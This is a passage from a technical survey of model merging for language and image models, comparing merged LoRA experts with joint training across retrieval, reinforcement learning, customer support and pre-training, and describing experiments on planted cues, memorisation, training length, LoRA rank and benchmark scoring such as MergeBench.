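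In the image-classification experiments, these methods easily beat simple averaging and task arithmetic. Those experiments aimed to keep each expert's narrow skill at full strength, and each task had its own list of possible answers. MERIT's experts share one output layer, and each trained on a broad group of tasks, so a modest average of their changes may be closer to what scores well on the benchmarks.

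### Merging and joint training in three applications

#### Biomedical retrieval

A retrieval model finds passages that answer a question. It turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) divided about 1.4 million training pairs into four groups: real medical questions, synthetic medical questions, general web search and general language understanding. The study trained one LoRA expert on each group, merged the experts and compared the result with a single LoRA model trained on all the pairs.

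Each training example also includes a "hard negative", a passage that looks relevant but does not answer the question. GPT-5 wrote these passages for some training runs, including those of the joint models. The table shows NDCG@10, averaged over 12 medical and general tasks. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results. The best expert and the best merge were selected from several versions.

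| Base model | Weights | Best expert | Joint training | Best merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.592 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 0.598 | 0.605 | 0.617 |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 billion | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.671 |

Merging did better for every base model, by 0.007 to 0.023. GPT-5's negatives do not explain this lead, because merging was still ahead by 0.015 to 0.019 for the three smaller models when both methods used only the original negatives.

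The experts and the joint model trained on essentially the same pairs with the same settings, but the merge had other advantages. Khattab and colleagues chose its coefficients by trying different values on development data from four retrieval tasks. Two of these tasks are also among the 12 test tasks, though with different questions, and a third comes from the same collection as one of the test tasks. They did not comparably tune the joint model's data proportions. The search often gave one expert almost no weight. In the best task arithmetic merge for Gemma, the language understanding expert had a coefficient of 0.01 and the real medical expert 0.84. A coefficient near zero effectively discards a training set that does not help, which is not possible after joint training.

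The merge can also have more capacity. Each LoRA expert had the same rank as the single joint adapter, so four experts together can change the weights in up to four times as many directions. A joint adapter of higher rank, or joint training of all the weights, would have tested the effect of this extra capacity. Three of the four merging methods beat joint training for all four base models. The fourth, which Khattab and colleagues call linear merging, scored 0.623 with Phi-4, below the joint model's 0.629. They ran each configuration only once.

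They also report that about 87% of weight changes had conflicting signs across the experts and suggest that this favours TIES and DARE. But if signs were random, four experts would conflict on 87.5% of weights, so the reported rate may reflect no more conflict than chance. Consistent with this, task arithmetic and TIES had the same score, 0.632, averaged over the four base models.

#### Reinforcement learning

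In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where hidden tests check the results. McClendon trained one LoRA expert on the easiest tasks (difficulty 1), another on harder ones (difficulty 2), and a joint model on both. All three used the same reinforcement learning recipe, with the share of a task's tests passed as the reward.

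McClendon merged the experts with TIES and with RAM+, which averages the weight changes that several experts made and enlarges those that only one made. For the same 168 held-out tasks, the table shows how many the model completed fully and the average share of tests it passed.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, difficulty 1 | 21 | 0.379 |
| Expert, difficulty 2 | 23 | 0.523 |
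| Joint training | 27 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 0.459 |

Merging and joint training were indistinguishable in the number of tasks completed. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge did not, and the merge solved 13 that the joint model did not. With so few solved tasks, this comparison could easily miss a real difference of several points. Of the 168 tasks, 63 were at the highest difficulty level, and no model solved more than one or two of those.

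The merges passed a significantly smaller share of tests than the jointly trained model. They also passed a smaller share than the difficulty-2 expert, although they had completed slightly more tasks. McClendon warns against treating this measure as proof that merging fails, since the merges and that expert swap places between measures and each model trained only once. But joint training came first on both measures. The merges' shares of 0.446 and 0.459 are close to the two experts' mean of 0.451, so on this measure merging roughly averaged the experts' performance instead of combining their strengths.

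Because performance later declined, McClendon used each expert after five training iterations and the joint model after nine, so the merge drew on slightly more training, ten iterations in total. The experts' task vectors had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and their signs agreed on 51.9% of the weights that both experts had changed, which is close to chance. Although the changes barely overlapped in direction, the merged model was no better than joint training.

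#### Customer support

*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared training strategies for customer support, including separate experts, joint training and merging. The four public and four private datasets covered tasks such as classifying a customer's intent, answering questions from a knowledge base and summarising conversations. Joint training of all the weights nearly matched the separate experts, each tested on its own task. On the public tasks, the experts scored 1.2 points higher on average across 13 models.

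Merging several experts with TIES did not match joint training on the same examples, and adding a fourth expert did not raise the average score. However, the public datasets were unequal, with 26,872 examples for intent classification and 200 for question answering. The experts' weights therefore probably moved very different distances from the base model's, and TIES favours the expert that moved furthest. Laskar and colleagues tested no other method for combining several experts, and a method that balances them might have done better.

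Dilution is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Laskar and colleagues halved each expert's changes by averaging it equally with its base model, and models with at least 4 billion weights lost at most 2.6 points on the experts' own tasks, averaged over a group of tasks. TIES also does not shrink changes that only one expert made. Interference seems more likely, because the tasks required very different kinds of output. An expert trained to choose a label for a call's outcome scored below 5 on every task that required writing text. Averaging with the base model recovered much of that lost ability. For Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, it raised scores on the private tasks an expert had not trained on by 16.3 points on average.

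### Domain experts in pre-training

Earlier experiments with a fixed budget were on pre-training, and most of them combined the experts' predictions instead of their weights. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) introduced *Branch-Train-Merge*, which Branch-Train-MiX is named after. They copied a partly trained language model, trained each copy on one domain, such as scientific or legal text, and added these experts to a growing collection. New experts could start from a mixture of those already in the collection.

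With equal training compute, the collection had lower perplexity than a single ordinary language model, both on the domains it had trained on and on others. The gains grew with the number of domains. Ensembles of experts trained on random splits of the data did not perform well, so in this setting the experts had to be trained on different subjects.

One way to combine such experts shows why. The system estimates how likely it is that the text so far belongs to each expert's domain, and weights the experts' predictions accordingly:

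p(next token | text) = Σᵢ pᵢ(next token | text) · p(domain i | text)

If all domains are equally common, p(domain i | text) is proportional to the probability that expert i assigns to the text so far. If a legal expert assigns a contract a hundred times the probability that a medical expert does, the legal expert gets about 99% of their combined weight. Experts trained on random shares of the same data would assign the contract similar probabilities, so the system would average several models, each trained on less data. Training the experts on separate domains lets the system rely mostly on the one with the most relevant training.

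A merged model cannot do this, because it uses the same weights for every text. The success of domain experts in Branch-Train-Merge is therefore stronger evidence for routing than for weight averaging.

Experts can also differ in how much training they receive. Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025) tested this in *HDEE* at a fixed computing budget, using the formula above to combine three language models. They classed scientific papers as hard, Wikipedia topics as moderate, and a mixture of court cases, simple Wikipedia articles and children's stories as easy. In the baseline, all experts were the same size and trained for 400 steps per domain. One alternative trained the experts for the easy, moderate and hard data for 300, 400 and 500 steps, and another made them small, medium and large.

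At least one version with unequal experts had the lowest perplexity in 20 of 21 test domains, though seven of these were exact ties. The ties were all on Wikipedia topics, where every system relied on the same medium expert. Many of the other differences were small. With experts of 115 million weights, giving hard domains more steps lowered perplexity from 31.9 to 31.5 on mathematics and from 48.1 to 48.0 on physics.

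A less expected result was that cutting the steps for easy domains from 400 to 200 lowered perplexity on court cases from 67.7 to 64.7 in experiments with much smaller models. Each expert trained on three domains in turn, so the shorter training on the later domains probably erased less of what the expert had learned about court cases. Perplexity on the children's stories, which came last, rose from 8.8 to 9.6. Ersoy and colleagues compared these systems only with other groups of domain experts, not with joint training or random splits, so the experiment compares ways to divide a budget among experts but does not test whether to divide it.

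### Making experts less specialised

MERIT makes experts more different by separating conflicting tasks. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, giving each expert some of the others' data.

One experiment began with a maths expert and a code expert, each trained from Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 examples from its own domain. As the code expert's share of the merge grew, the score on MATH-500 fell from about 85 to below 50, while the score on MBPP+ rose. No intermediate proportion matched both experts in their own domains.

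Kim and colleagues then trained two experts on mixtures, one with 70% maths and 30% code examples and the other with the reverse. Each expert again saw 10,000 examples, so the totals were still 10,000 maths and 10,000 code examples, and only their division between the experts changed. Merges of the mixed experts did well on both domains over a wide range of proportions. This is the clearest case in which less diverse experts gave a better merged model for a fixed amount of data.

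They found a similar problem with answer styles. One expert learned to give short direct answers and another to write out long reasoning, and the merged model was supposed to use the style the prompt requested. Instead, the length of its answers depended on which expert had the larger coefficient. When the experts were trained on 70/30 mixtures of the two styles, the merged model kept the styles separate, presumably because each expert had learned to choose the style based on the prompt's instruction.

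#### Choosing the mixtures

The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats training and merging over several rounds:

1. Train one expert per domain from the current base model. In the first round each expert sees only its own domain.
2. Merge the experts with many different sets of coefficients and test every merged model on all domains.
3. Use the merged model with the best average score as the base model for the next round.
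4. For each expert, find the coefficients that give the best score in its domain without lowering the others below a set threshold.
5. Use those coefficients to choose the mixture on which the expert trains next.

If the best code model in the first round comes from coefficients of 0.7 for code and 0.3 for maths, the code expert trains on a 70/30 mixture of code and maths data in the second round. In later rounds, the coefficients multiply the mixtures that the experts already used. This relies on merging coefficients behaving like data proportions when training is short, which follows from treating task vectors as gradients. Returning to one shared model after every round also stops the experts from drifting far apart.

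With experts in maths, code and instruction following, the method had a higher average score than plain weighted merging, TIES and DARE combined with TIES on both Qwen3-4B-Base and the 7-billion-weight OLMo. It used 70% and 75% of the ordinary experts' training budget, respectively. It also beat MergeMix, which uses the best merging coefficients as data proportions and trains one model on that mixture. The lead over MergeMix may come partly from extra data, because the three experts had 10,000 examples each, while a MergeMix mixture had 10,000 in total.

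Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reusing the mixtures and coefficients they had found for the 4-billion-parameter model. Every method received three passes of training.

| Method | MATH-500 | MBPP+ | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with equal coefficients | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| One model, equal data mixture | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
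| Mixture-Trained Merging | 32.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |

Mixture-Trained Merging did better than the plain merge on code and on following instructions but five points worse on maths. Kim and colleagues describe the baselines as matched in size, but their budget leaves out the search for mixtures on the larger model. Training for the same number of passes also doesn't guarantee training on the same number of tokens. If the single model's mixture had 10,000 examples, as in the main experiments, that model trained on a third as much text as the three experts together.

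### Which differences between experts helped

Separating conflicting tasks helped MERIT on questions about images and made no clear difference on text. It helped most where a jointly trained model forgot how to give long answers. Merging specialised experts failed on the customer-support tasks and the two styles of answering, although these also involved conflicting kinds of output. One likely reason is that MERIT's base model could already hold a conversation, so the merge only had to preserve that ability. The merged answering-style model needed to gain two behaviours and know when to use each, and an expert that has seen only one style cannot learn when to switch.

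Training length probably matters too. Choi and Kim started from an instruction-tuned model, trained for one pass, and found no loss barriers between the experts. Kim and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, trained until accuracy stopped improving, and found large drops in accuracy between the experts. Both results fit the theory of diverse weight averaging, in which different errors help only while the weights stay close together.

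Dividing the data by subject helped most when the system kept the experts separate. Branch-Train-Merge needed this division, and FlexOlmo kept all of its maths expert's ability by giving that expert its own block, although joint training on all the data still did better overall. When the experts had to become one set of weights, maths and code experts merged better if each had trained on a little of the other's data. Randomly assigning whole tasks to experts made little difference, and dividing tasks by difficulty brought no measurable gain over joint training in AppWorld.

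## Experiments on which knowledge survives merging

Maths and code experts merged better when each had trained on some of the other's data. A likely reason is that averaging mostly keeps what all the experts learned and weakens what only one of them learned. This pattern appeared in experiments that planted a recognisable piece of knowledge in one or more experts and looked for it after the merge.

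### Planted cues in images

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, started from a small image classifier that correctly sorted 61.3% of new photographs into 100 categories. They trained copies of it on photographs, half of which carried a cue, a patch of five by five pixels that identified the category. The copies still needed the rest of the image to classify the other half. One cue was a coloured patch in the top left corner, with a different hue for each category. The other was a patch of black and white noise in the bottom right corner, with a different pattern for each category.

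Each expert classified about 99% of test images correctly when its own cue was present and about 61% when there was no cue. The researchers then measured accuracy along the line between two experts. In every pair, the first expert had learned the colour cue, and the second had learned either the noise cue or the same colour cue. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of the second expert in the merge | Colour cue shown, only the first expert learned it | Colour cue shown, both experts learned it | No cue shown |
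|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 60.9 |
| 0.1 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 61.0 |
| 0.3 | 79.0 | 97.2 | 60.9 |
| 0.5 | 65.0 | 96.7 | 60.9 |
| 0.7 | 61.6 | 97.2 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 59.4 | 98.5 | 60.8 |

Averaging the two experts equally kept about a tenth of the colour cue's benefit when only one expert had learned the cue, and nearly all of it when both had. In the first case, halving that expert's weight change therefore removed much more than half of its effect. No mixture performed well on both cues. With a 0.7 share of the noise expert, accuracy was 65.5% on images with the noise cue and 61.6% on images with the colour cue. Hess and colleagues tested only averages, whose coefficients sum to one, so adding both task vectors with larger coefficients might have kept more of the benefit.

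Merging preserved more of the colour cue when the second expert was trained from the first expert instead of from the original classifier. The equal average of the two experts then scored 79.7% on photographs with the cue, compared with 65.0% when both started from the original classifier, even though the second expert alone had lost nearly all of the cue. As the weights in the average shifted from one expert to the other, accuracy on photographs without a cue peaked at 62.7%, slightly above either expert alone.

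### Planted rules and memorised articles in language models

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, had already seen the same pattern in text. They trained copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted artificial tokens into some reviews so that a simple rule gave the answer. One rule made a review negative if one particular token came before another. Every expert learned its rule almost perfectly and also learned to classify ordinary reviews.

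When two experts with different rules were interpolated, accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady, but both rules weakened around the midpoint. When two experts shared one rule and each had one of its own, the shared rule survived merging with a small drop in accuracy. Averaging six experts, each with a different rule, reduced accuracy on all six rules to about chance, although the merged model classified ordinary reviews better than the experts did. A model trained jointly on the six datasets lost only a few of the rules.

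Two experts can give the same answers and still merge badly. In one pair, one expert's rule was a special case of the other's, so both scored perfectly on the narrower rule's test, but accuracy on that test dropped partway along the line between the two models. The experts had apparently solved the test in different ways, and the merge preserved neither method.

Zaman and colleagues also used Fisher information to find which weights mattered for each skill. The experts relied on similar weights for shared skills and on different weights for their separate rules. This suggests that dilution is a main cause of the fading.

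#### Memorised articles

The same study fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each for ten passes, enough for the copies to memorise them. The three sets had 1,000 articles in common. The memorisation score compares the likelihoods that the base model and the fine-tuned model give an article. It is 1 for the base model, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

| Model | Articles only expert A saw | Articles all three saw | Perplexity on new articles |
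|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| Expert A | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3 |
| Expert B | 1.50 | 0.22 | 35.8 |
| Average of the three experts | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| Joint training | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The averaged model kept almost all of the memory of the shared articles and lost much of the memory of the others. Zaman and colleagues suggest protecting personal information by splitting a dataset among experts and then merging the experts. However, the merged model's score of 0.66 is well below 1, so it still remembered something of the unshared articles. Details that appear in several experts' data would also survive.

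Merging can also weaken an unwanted behavior if only one expert has it. Zaman and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets in which 80% of the positive examples came from young authors and 80% of the negative ones from old authors. Averaging it with a classifier that had a similar bias about gender cut the difference between its predictions for young and old authors from 0.185 to 0.063, and accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.1%. Joint training on both datasets cut the difference to 0.099 and raised accuracy to 89.4%. It also reduced gender bias slightly more than merging did. Joint training helps here because each dataset is balanced on the attribute that the other distorts, so pooling them weakens both biases. In contrast, pooling the film reviews left each planted rule as reliable as before.

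### Training length

If merging keeps what experts share, the last stage of fine-tuning may add little to a merged model, because by then each expert is mostly learning the quirks of its own data. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged those trained for the same number of steps. They used the smaller CLIP model for the eight image tasks and a T5 model with 220 million weights for seven language tasks. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, and the shorter training length is the one that worked best for both merging methods.

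| Experts | Steps | Separate experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights trained | 256 | 88.4 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| CLIP, all weights trained | 2,048 | 89.9 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 128 | – | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 2,048 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 50.7 |
| T5, all weights trained | 256 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| T5, all weights trained | 2,048 | 82.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 |

Longer training improved the experts but generally made the merged models worse. After step 128, the LoRA experts for images gained only about one point, while the TIES merge lost 16. Methods that separate singular directions lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the image tasks with fully trained experts. Plain averaging of fully trained experts did not get worse with longer training, but its best score on the image tasks was only 65.9. Longer training makes the weight changes larger, which may offset some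 of the dilution. Task arithmetic showed the same rise and fall with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion weights.

Shorter training can improve a merge without weakening the experts. Horoi and colleagues also stopped training each T5 expert when its accuracy on held-out data had failed to improve for five checks, 100 steps apart. These experts trained for 485 steps on average and scored 82.3, as high as those trained for 2,048 steps. Merging them with TIES gave 76.9, compared with 72.2 for the experts trained longer. Part of the gain came from letting training length vary by task.

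The problem remained when the experts were kept as parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Even after further training on all the tasks, mixtures built from overtrained LoRA experts scored about two points lower than those built from experts trained for less time.

#### Hard examples

Horoi and colleagues traced the loss to a small group of training images. They rated each image's difficulty after 32 steps by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the right answer. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so these images drove most of the later training.

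To test whether the model was memorising them, the researchers trained 40 models on each image dataset and left out a different random selection of easy, middling and hard images each time. The memorisation score of an image x is

mem(x) = average confidence in the right answer with x in the training data − average confidence without x

It stayed near zero for easy images and at about 0.05 for images of medium difficulty. For hard images, it rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048.

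They then looked at images that an expert classified correctly and the merged model got wrong. More than half were among the hardest 30%. This supports the idea that merging loses what the experts memorised, but an expert is probably also less sure of its answers on hard images, so any disturbance would affect those answers first. Removing even the hardest 1% of images from the training data made the merged models worse.

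#### The opposite result for TIES

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) repeated the test on Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. They trained LoRA experts for maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest loss on held-out data, defined that as length 1, and saved copies at lengths from 0.25 to 5. The table gives the lengths that worked best, which varied by domain, and the largest model's mean score over the four domains other than safety.

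| Merging method | Best lengths, 0.8 billion | Best lengths, 2 billion | Best lengths, 4 billion | Score at length 1, 4 billion | Score at best lengths, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25–1 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.75 | 48.1 | 54.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.25–3 | 0.25–3 | 0.25–2 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| TIES | 1.5–3 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| DARE with TIES | 2–5 | 0.25–5 | 3–5 | 51.5 | 55.1 |

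Plain averaging worked best with undertrained experts, and TIES with overtrained ones. On school maths, the accuracy of the largest model's plain average fell from 64.8% at training length 0.25 to 20.3% at length 5, while that of the TIES merge rose from 60.3% to 66.7% at length 3. The base model scored 61.6% and the maths expert 78.0%, so even the better merges kept less than a third of the expert's gain.

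The scores at the best training lengths overstate what a user could get, because they use a different length for each domain and no single merged model reached them. Overtraining did not make TIES the best method. With 2 billion weights, TIES scored 39.5 at its best lengths, compared with 40.5 for plain averaging of undertrained experts and 43.7 for task arithmetic.

To measure safety, the researchers recorded the share of harmful requests each model refused. The 4-billion-weight TIES merge refused 53.5% at length 1 and 68.5% at length 3, while plain averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25.5%. But the 2-billion-weight TIES merge refused 36.0% at length 1 and only 16.5% at length 3.

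Kozodoi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing TIES to a random forest, which averages many overfitted decision trees. They hypothesize that overtrained experts have learned more about their tasks but also differ more from one another, and that trimming and sign election remove some of the differences before the merge. The loss barriers between their experts grew with training but stayed below 0.35, which suggests that LoRA kept the experts in the same region.

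#### What could reconcile the two studies

Both studies found that plain averaging of LoRA experts works best after short training. They disagree about TIES. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning cannot explain this disagreement, because overtraining hurt TIES most in Horoi's LoRA experiments, which are the most similar to Kozodoi's.

Kozodoi and colleagues point to their higher LoRA rank, 16 instead of 8. Horoi and colleagues found that higher ranks reduced the damage from overtraining, but that does not explain why overtraining would help. Another suggestion is the constant learning rate, which lets an expert keep changing after its best point. But Horoi's fully trained T5 experts also had a constant rate, and their TIES merge still got worse. The training lengths are also similar, since 2,048 steps is about four times the 485 steps at which early stopping ended T5 training on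 average.

The type of model remains a possible cause. Qwen 3.5 models write free text, while the CLIP experts choose from fixed lists of answers. The strength of the merge may matter too. Kozodoi and colleagues searched for the best coefficient only for task arithmetic, and their TIES merges always kept half of each task vector. If those merges were too weak, longer training would have helped by making the changes larger, and a higher coefficient might have done the same for experts trained only briefly. Neither study tested this.

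A third result favours long training. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) trained pairs of LoRA experts on unrelated puzzles for between one and 12 passes. With longer training, the merged model's accuracy on the experts' own puzzles rose from 0.76 to 0.95. These tasks were simple and had little in common, so there was little to make the experts interfere with each other. Since the best length depends on the method and the tasks, Horoi and colleagues recommend that developers publish copies of an expert from partway through training as well as the final version.

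### What the base model already knew

The studies of training length compare whole groups of experts. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, asked instead why one expert's knowledge survives when another's, trained in the same way, does not. They gave each task vector τ a mergeability score:

S(τ) = average over random sets of partners of f(θ₀ + merge(τ, partners))

Here f tests the merged model on the question or task that τ was trained for.

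In the first experiment, the researchers used 1,931 factual questions, each with eight possible answers. They set aside the 1,107 that the base model, a Llama with 3 billion weights, answered correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA expert on the relevant Wikipedia page. Of these experts, 639 then answered their question correctly, so each of their task vectors corrected one known error. The researchers merged each of these vectors repeatedly with 50 random others, using the LoRA merging method KnOTS.

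The scores did not follow the binomial distribution expected if every correction had the same chance of surviving, so some corrections survived more reliably than others. The best predictor was the gap between the probability that the base model gave to its most probable answer and the probability it gave to the correct one. Corrections survived best where this gap was small. This fits the dilution in the planted-cue experiments, since a weakened change can still make the correct answer the most probable one if the gap was already small.

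Other likely causes had little effect. The size of the weight change was only weakly correlated with the score (rank correlation 0.10). Neither the length of the Wikipedia page nor the base model's perplexity on it showed a clear trend. One irregularity was that the corrections that survived every merge included some for questions where the base model ranked the correct answer low.

A second experiment used 81 experts from a public collection, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. The merged model was more accurate on tasks that the base model, Mistral 7B, already did well. This is weaker evidence, because a merge that erased everything an expert had learned would still score 90% on a task where the base model scored 90%. The experiment with factual questions avoids this problem because the base model initially answered all of them wrong.

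Rahamim and colleagues used the finding to set merging coefficients. They gave each expert a share that rises as the base model's accuracy on its task falls:

wᵢ = exp((1 − aᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − aⱼ)/T)

where aᵢ is the base model's accuracy on task i and T controls how unequal the shares are. In one trial with four tasks, the two tasks that the base model did badly kept more of their improvement than with equal shares, and the other two lost little or nothing.

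### Disagreement between the experts

In the same study, corrections that had survived every earlier merge kept surviving whichever partners the researchers chose. Rahamim and colleagues concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the task vector itself and not much on its partners. Gilestro ran experiments in which the experts sometimes contradicted each other, and reached a different conclusion.

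Gilestro built 39 pairs of LoRA experts from Qwen2.5. Some pairs learned opposite conventions for the same prompt, such as sorting a list in ascending or descending order when the instruction does not say which. Others trained on the same prompts without any conflict, or trained for different lengths on unrelated tasks. Before each merge, Gilestro asked both experts the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. Gilestro then measured the damage from merging as how much worse the merged model performed than sending each task to the expert trained for it.

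The rank correlation between disagreement and damage was 0.45. Counting only cases in which both experts were confident barely changed it, to 0.46. When Gilestro left out each type of pair in turn and predicted its damage from the others, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.40. Disagreement therefore helps predict damage but leaves much of it unexplained.

Neither the distance between the experts' weights nor the cosine between their task vectors predicted the damage from merging. The cosine at first looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, because pairs with similar vectors merged worse. But in that first set of pairs, the experts that conflicted had also trained on the same prompts, which makes task vectors similar. After Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflicting, the correlation fell to 0.03.

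Direct tests support the idea that conflicting training data contributes to knowledge loss in merging. When all the shared training examples taught opposite conventions, the merged language models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs on the questions those conventions affected, while the experts scored 0.23 to 0.25. In small image classifiers, accuracy after merging fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of categories with contradictory labels rose, and reordering the neurons did not help. Joint training would also lose some of this accuracy, since no single model can follow both conventions. Sending each question to the right expert avoids the problem only because the choice of expert already reflects which convention the user wants.

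The two studies are consistent if the kind of partner matters only when the experts contradict each other. The facts in Rahamim's experiment concerned different people and things, so no partner had learned a conflicting answer.

### LoRA rank and the loss of one expert

In *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks*, Xie, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) examined how the merging method can drop an expert whose knowledge is sound. They trained 36 Qwen 3.5 experts, each for maths, instruction following or multilingual questions, using three model sizes and LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Every merge combined one expert from each domain.

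Plain averaging did not need the three experts to have the same rank. Allowing different ranks changed its mean score by −0.1 to +1.8 points, while TIES lost 4.0 points with the largest model, lost 0.5 with the smallest, and gained 0.4 with the middle one. Differences below about 1.4 points were within the noise.

Several methods combine the experts' singular directions and keep only as many as the highest rank among the experts. With three experts of equal rank, this keeps about a third of the directions, whatever that rank is. Keeping the strongest directions favours the expert with the largest changes. At rank 16, the maths expert accounted for 93% of what remained, the multilingual expert 6% and the instruction expert 1%.

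With the 4-billion-weight model and different ranks, TIES scored 61.2 on the instruction test and KnOTS scored 54.0, compared with 79.3 for plain averaging and 81.7 for the separate expert. Keeping only the strongest singular directions scored 78.7, so choosing by size cannot be the only cause of the low scores. Xie and colleagues suspect that the trimming and sign votes in TIES and KnOTS add to the damage.

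Their own method chooses directions by the effect they should have on the loss:

utility = −σ (uᵀGv)

Here σ, u and v again describe one singular direction, and G is the combined gradient of the three tasks. A positive value means that adding the direction should lower the loss. This method scored 82.3 on the instruction test and kept all three experts' abilities. Its mean over the three domains was 78.4, which is within the noise of the 77.8 for plain averaging. It needs 64 validation examples per domain to calculate the gradient.

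### Confining experts to little-used directions

The experts themselves can also train in a way that disturbs less of the base model. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, introduced subspace tuning, which splits each weight matrix of the base model into singular directions and freezes the strongest 99% of them. At every training step the method removes the part of the update that touches those directions:

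Π(ΔW) = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

U and V contain the protected output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix. With these directions protected, training can change only 41 output directions and 41 input directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

Subspace tuning was enough to teach a model a new subject. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 60.2 on science questions before fine-tuning, 76.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.4 after subspace tuning. Its average on five general tests fell from 81.0 to 47.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 80.1 with subspace tuning. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, lost eight points even with subspace tuning, so the method protects large models better.

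Chavan and colleagues then trained separate experts in science, medicine and finance and added their task vectors at full strength. Merged ordinary experts performed far worse than the separate experts. Merged pairs of subspace-tuned experts performed close to the level of the separate experts, and adding the third expert reduced performance less than it did with ordinary experts.

Interference decreased even though all three subspace-tuned experts had to fit their changes into the same few directions. This suggests that much of the usual damage comes from disturbing the base model's main directions, on which every domain depends. However, adding task vectors at full strength is a harsh test for ordinary experts, and a tuned coefficient would probably have narrowed the gap.

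## Benchmarks of merged models across domains

Benchmarks measure whole abilities, such as programming or refusing harmful requests, whereas planted cues and single facts let researchers follow one piece of knowledge through a merge. Most comparisons of merging methods use benchmarks, and their results depend a good deal on how researchers combine many test scores into one number.

### How researchers score gains and losses

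The usual score is the one that Ilharco and colleagues used for task arithmetic, averaged here over n domains:

normalised score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (merged model's score on domain i / expert i's score on domain i)

In the invented example below, two merges of the same five experts get the same normalised score.

| Domain | Base model | Expert | Merge A | Merge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40 | 60 | 54 | 63 |
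| Code | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Medicine | 56 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Law | 72 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| Normalised score | 64% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Merge A scores 10% below the expert in every domain. Merge B matches or beats the expert in four domains but refuses almost no harmful requests. Its small gains on maths and code partly hide this loss of refusals when the scores are combined. Because each score is measured relative to the expert's, the same gain counts for more where the expert's score is low. Five extra points add 10% on code but would add only 6% on law.

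The base model already gets 64% without any fine-tuning. A stricter measure counts only the improvement that fine-tuning brought:

share kept = (merged − base) / (expert − base)

By this measure, Merge A kept 87% of the safety expert's improvement and none of the legal expert's. This percentage is unreliable when an expert barely improved on the base model, because the denominator is then close to zero.

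Neither measure covers subjects that no expert trained on. For those, researchers divide the merged model's score on general tests by the base model's score. A ratio below 100% means that the merged model has lost some general knowledge. Researchers can also merge many different sets of experts and count how often the merged model beats the base model, but this treats a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of ten.

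### MergeBench

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the experts in *MergeBench* specifically for merging. They started with eight base models, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion weights and of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. From each base model they trained five experts, one each in following instructions, maths, understanding many languages, code and safety. All 40 experts had two passes of supervised fine-tuning, and the maths experts of the larger models also had reinforcement learning. The training sets ranged from about 6,000 multilingual examples to 591,000 maths problems. The safety tests reward refusing harmful requests, and one checks that a model doesn't also refuse harmless ones.

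The benchmark includes three methods not described so far. RegMean chooses each merged layer's weights so that the layer's outputs stay close to each expert's outputs on that expert's training examples. Consensus task arithmetic keeps only the weight changes that matter to at least two tasks. Localize-and-Stitch merges only the part of each task vector needed for its task, which it finds by training a mask or by taking the largest changes.

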